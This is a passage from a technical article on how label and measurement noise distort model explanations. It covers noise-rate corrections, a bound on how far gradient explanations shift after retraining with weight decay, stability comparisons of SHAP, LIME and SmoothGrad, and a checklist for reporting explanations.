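| 20% in both | 37.5% and 22.5% | −15 points |
| 0% and 30% | 30% and 25.7% | −4.3 points |
| 0% and 40% (correct) | 30% and 30% | 0 |
| 0% and 50% | 30% and 36% | +6 points |

Correcting both districts with the doctors' overall miss rate of 20% makes the false effect larger. The correction has to use a separate rate for each district, and more generally for each combination of inputs that affects the errors. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) writes these rates as a function of the input. They are hard to obtain. Even after measuring 200 patients in the poorer district, the clinic would have a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of about 28% to 52%, so the corrected risk could be anywhere from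 25% to 38%.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known error rates the bottleneck of such methods. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) first estimates the rates from the noisy data, then uses them to correct the loss. Some estimators use the range of the predicted probabilities. If some patients are certain to be ill, the highest recorded rate of illness among similar patients is 1 − ρ₁, where ρ₁ is the miss rate, the share of ill patients recorded as healthy. In the hypertension data, nobody is certain to be ill and the highest recorded rate is 30%, so this method would wrongly estimate the miss rate at 70%.

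If uniform flips are the only errors in the labels, retraining is unnecessary. Dividing every SHAP score on the probability scale by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the fraction of labels flipped, restores its size if the model has learned the noisy probabilities well. The division also magnifies chance errors, by a factor of five when 40% of labels are flipped.

### When training restores accuracy but not the explanation

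Many methods for handling noisy labels aim only to make a model's decisions correct. In the gene example, the decisions were already the best possible, so these methods would not correct the distorted explanation.

The 2025 experiments with concept bottleneck models suggest a similar gap between protecting predictions and protecting explanations. Concept Preference Optimization protected species predictions much better than concept predictions, and with sharpness-aware training, the weights linking concepts to species were still badly distorted at high noise levels. This evidence comes from one kind of model, and feature attributions might recover better.

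### How far an explanation moves after retraining

Other researchers try to keep explanations stable when the data change. A bank may tell a rejected applicant that low income was the main reason. If it then retrains its model on slightly different data and credit history becomes the main reason, her efforts to earn more may be wasted. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) derive a limit on how much a gradient explanation can change after such retraining.

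They start with the network's parameters, θ₁ before and θ₂ after further training on the changed data, and show that

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L·d/γ) + C

Here d is the distance between the datasets, calculated by pairing each old record with a new one so that the average distance within the pairs is as small as possible. L measures how sharply the loss can change when an input changes, and C is a constant expected to be small. γ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. A strong penalty pulls every solution towards zero, so two solutions can't be far apart. Quadrupling γ halves the formula's first term, and quadrupling the noise doubles it.

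The shift in the explanation is then at most the shift in the parameters times a second factor, which measures how strongly the gradients depend on the parameters. For a network with one hidden layer and normally distributed inputs, this factor is at most

‖θ‖ + β·φ(θ)

averaged over the parameters between θ₁ and θ₂. The term φ(θ) is another measure of the size of the weights, and β is the maximum curvature of the activation function, which each unit of the network applies to its input. The common ReLU function is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, so its slope jumps at zero and a tiny change can switch a unit's contribution to the gradient on or off. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU with a limited curvature.

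Meyer and colleagues intend the limit to show which choices help, not to predict the actual shift. The limit also assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and has a single minimum.

### Experiments with Gaussian noise and newer data

The researchers tested these predictions on three datasets: national life expectancy (2,928 records), loan decisions (9,871) and income (32,561). They added Gaussian noise to the training inputs of the loan and income data. For life expectancy, they compared models trained on data from before 2012 with models trained on data from all years. Each trial with added noise compared one original network with ten retrained on different noisy copies of the data.

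On the life-expectancy data, retraining without weight decay moved the gradients by 0.295 on average. The shift fell to 0.150 with a weight decay of 0.001 and to 0.003 with 0.01. With a weight decay of 0.001, replacing ReLU with softplus reduced the shift further, to 0.102 for one version and 0.076 for a smoother one. Test accuracy stayed nearly the same. The loan and income data showed the same general pattern, though less clearly for curvature in some tests. Smaller learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes through the data also made explanations on the loan data more stable.

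Part of the fall from 0.295 to 0.003 may occur simply because weight decay can shrink the gradients, and smaller gradients have smaller differences. But weight decay also made the lists of the five highest-ranked features more stable, and those lists don't depend on the overall size of the gradients.

The next table compares explanation methods for ReLU networks with a weight decay of 0.001 and noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the loan and income data. Each cell gives the average share of the top five features that kept both their rank and their sign, then the share of records for which all five did.

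| Method | Life expectancy | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 61% and 3% | 55% and 1% | 85% and 38% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% and 90% | 94% and 90% | 98% and 94% |
| LIME | 59% and 6% | 66% and 7% | 97% and 84% |
| SHAP | 61% and 5% | 70% and 9% | 84% and 32% |

After retraining, SHAP would have given fewer than one in ten loan applicants the same five reasons. High agreement on the income data means little because the data have only six features, so any two lists of five must share at least four. LIME and SHAP can also vary between runs on the same model, which may account for some of their disagreement. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many slightly altered copies of the record, so small irregularities in the network cancel out.

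The theory doesn't cover wrong labels. The distance d compares only the attributes, so it is zero if somebody flips half of the labels and leaves the attributes alone, even though the model and its explanation could then change completely. The experiments didn't include label noise either.

### A stable explanation can be consistently wrong

Weight decay makes explanations more consistent with each other, but it can also make them less accurate. In the earlier example, the risk score is twice the true blood pressure, and the cuff's errors vary as much as the true values do. The table gives the slope that a linear model learns with a training penalty of γ times the squared slope.

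| Penalty γ | Slope from exact readings | Slope from cuff readings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With the largest penalty, noise hardly affects the explanation, but the explanation understates the effect of blood pressure by 90% with either device. Meyer and colleagues advise using the largest weight decay that doesn't reduce accuracy, which would rule out such a penalty in this example. Their advice protects less well against excessive shrinkage in a classifier, because its coefficients can all shrink by the same factor without changing any decision. Weight decay also doesn't remove attenuation. Ting tried a range of strengths on an ordinary network, and the bias stayed the same.

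These experiments always compare against the original model, which learned from recorded data. If those records already contain systematic errors, as in the hypertension example, a perfectly stable explanation preserves them.

Corrections, by contrast, tend to move the estimate towards the truth on average but make it vary more, as the wider interval for creatinine shows. An applicant who needs to know what the bank's next model will score highly has good reason to prefer the stable explanation. A researcher who wants to know what affects health should accept some instability to reduce bias, unless the dataset is very small.

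Stopping training early is the measure most likely to both correct for error and make explanations more stable. It made the loan explanations more stable, and the SHAP maps in the aeroplane and automobile experiment deteriorated only late in training.

### What to report with an explanation

*Exploring regression dilution bias* recommends publishing the reliability of each attribute together with three sets of results: uncorrected, corrected for the attribute of interest, and corrected for all attributes where possible. That advice concerns regression coefficients, but it suits importance scores equally well. A useful report on an explanation would contain:

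- a statement of whether it is meant to describe the model or the world, with a fidelity score for the first purpose only;
- how the labels arose, and which groups are more likely to have wrong or missing ones;
- the reliability or misclassification rate of each important attribute, and whether it comes from repeated measurements, an outside study or a guess;
- the explanation with and without correction, over the whole range of plausible error rates;
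- how much the scores and ranks vary when the model is retrained and when the explainer is run again on the same model;
- the size of error that would overturn the main conclusion.

Gerlach-Wood and colleagues call the calculation behind the last item a tipping point analysis. It can be done even when nobody knows the true error rates. In the hypertension data, the effect of living in the poorer district disappears if doctors there find cases only 60% as often as doctors in the richer one. A reader who knows the two districts can judge whether that is likely.
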